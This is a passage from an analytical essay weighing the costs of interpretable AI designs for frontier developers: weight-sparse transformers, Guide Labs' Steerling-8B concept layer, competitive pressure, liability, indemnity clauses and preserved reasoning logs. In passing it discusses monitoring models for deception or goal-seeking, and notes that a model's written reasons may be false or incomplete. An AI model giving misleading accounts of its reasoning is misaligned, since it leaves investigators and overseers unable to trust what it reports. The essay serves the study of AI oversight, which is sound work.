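In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to zero, so that each artificial neuron had only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest *circuit*, or part of the network, that could perform a given task, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

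Reading a circuit can reveal a fault before it causes trouble. Researchers studied how one model decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two. They found that it judged nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model choose wrongly, and it did. An ordinary model of similar ability made the same mistake. But each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, and the tasks were very simple.

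The computing cost rules this design out for a frontier developer. If computing for an ordinary model cost $1 billion a year, a weight-sparse equivalent would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, while the largest saving in the table above was $170 million. Gao and colleagues see room to improve the efficiency but think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

Later work has made the small models easier to understand without removing the performance penalty. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can individually explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. But the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes a trade-off between capability and interpretability, and says it remains hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

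Gao and colleagues suggest that a cheaper use of the method would be to train a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking. Customers would keep using the ordinary model, so they would notice no loss of performance. The researchers have so far tried this only on simple coding tasks.

Steerling-8B, built by Guide Labs, is much closer to a commercial model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* how they labelled more than a trillion *tokens* (words or word fragments) of training text with over 33,000 concepts. They added a layer just before the output that expresses the model's internal state as a combination of these concepts, other concepts the model learned without labels, and a remainder. A user can see how much each concept contributed to any output.

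The base model's average was 6.2 points, or about 11 per cent, below the mean of the six similar-sized models. The gap was wider for models trained further to follow instructions, which are the kind customers mostly use. That version of Steerling averaged 33.6 on a different set of tests, 26 per cent below the mean of five comparable models, whose scores ranged from 27.9 to 55.4. These gaps can't be attributed entirely to readability, because the other models used more computing power and different training data.

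A fairer test compares models that differ only in whether they have the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues ran this test on smaller models, across a thousandfold range of compute. They found a small performance penalty that stayed constant with scale, although the large concept library hurt the smallest models' performance and makes the estimate less precise. They did not report results for an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the layer, so the penalty at Steerling's full size is unknown.

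This design could be affordable if its cost stays small. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on computing, and that spending rises in proportion to the number of parameters. A layer that adds 4 per cent to the parameters would cost $200 million a year, more than any saving in the table. Madsen and colleagues expect the same layer to add less than 1 per cent in a frontier model, which would bring the cost under $50 million. The savings might cover that, but they would also have to make up for any customers the developer lost because its model was less capable.

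The developer would be paying for less than the settings file in the hospital cart provides. Steerling's concepts describe what an output is about, so an investigator could learn that "explosives" contributed to an answer without learning the model's objective. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) shows how to trace a harmful answer to particular concepts and training documents, then suppress the concepts without retraining. An injured person's lawyers could use those documents to argue that the developer should have filtered its data, which could add to its liability exposure even though nobody could read the model's objective.

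It is also uncertain how far the concepts explain the model's behaviour. One objection, raised in a forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, is that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts did not drive its decisions. Madsen and colleagues tested this by turning concepts up and checking whether the text changed. At first, some of the less common concepts had no effect, however far the researchers turned them up. Extra training improved the results, but some of the model's output still comes from unlabelled concepts and from the remainder, which the researchers kept because removing it made the model noticeably less capable.

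### What competition does to the penalty

The profit a developer loses depends on what its rivals sell. Suppose a readable design makes the frontier developer's model slightly worse, and customers who provide 3 per cent of its revenue switch to better models. The developer loses $300 million in sales. If half of that was profit, it loses $150 million in profit, about as much as the richest developer in the table could save. If most rivals adopted the same design, customers would have fewer better models to switch to. If the developer then lost only 1 per cent of its revenue, the lost profit would be $50 million.

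Liability gives every rival within reach of the courts a similar reason to switch to an inspectable design. But a foreign company with no assets in the country where victims sue might be able to ignore the judgment, and it may not have to follow that country's insurance rules. It could keep its opaque design and take the customers who want the extra capability. People could also move to a free model with published weights.

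Investors care about future market share as well as this year's profit. In March 2025 they valued OpenAI at $300 billion, which Trout puts at about 75 times its last annual revenue. A permanent saving of $50 million a year is worth about $500 million today to an investor who wants a 10 per cent return. That is a sixth of 1 per cent of OpenAI's valuation, so even a slight loss of confidence in the company's position could cost its owners more. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their AI companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident.

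Anthropic's behaviour suggests that developers will make some sacrifices for safety but worry about falling behind. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warns that delaying a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it will slow down substantially only if the whole industry does. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that a month later the company delayed training its next model anyway and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Unlike a one-off delay, a less capable design could put a developer at a disadvantage with every model it releases.

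Customers will pay for safety when they notice the benefit. Trout expects developers to invest heavily in reducing made-up answers, because a company that solved this problem would win business. If a more readable design helped engineers fix these errors, the extra sales could offset part of the performance penalty.

### Contracts and cheaper records

Developers can also use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, says Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for third-party claims connected to their use of the service, including claims over the customer's data or breaches of Anthropic's policies. It also says the terms for software developers leave the risk of relying on the model's output with the user. If such clauses moved 60 per cent of the retained damages to customers who could pay,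 the $120 million fall in the table would shrink to $48 million.

These clauses have limits. An injured bystander has not signed the contract and can still sue the developer, which would then have to recover the money from its customer. A start-up customer could not repay much of a $48 billion judgment. Large customers can also negotiate protection from the developer, and Anthropic has already given some uncapped indemnities.

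Preserved reasoning logs may be the strongest alternative to a readable design, because a developer can keep them without making its model less capable. A model's written reasons may be false or incomplete, but an insurer might still value them. Suppose the insurer gave the frontier developer 15 points of the 25 per cent discount for storing these logs securely and letting investigators read them after an incident. The developer would save $18 million to $30 million a year, minus the cost of storage and any added exposure from what the logs contain. Switching to a readable design would save only the remaining 10 points, or $12 million to $20 million a year, and the developer would still bear the whole performance penalty.
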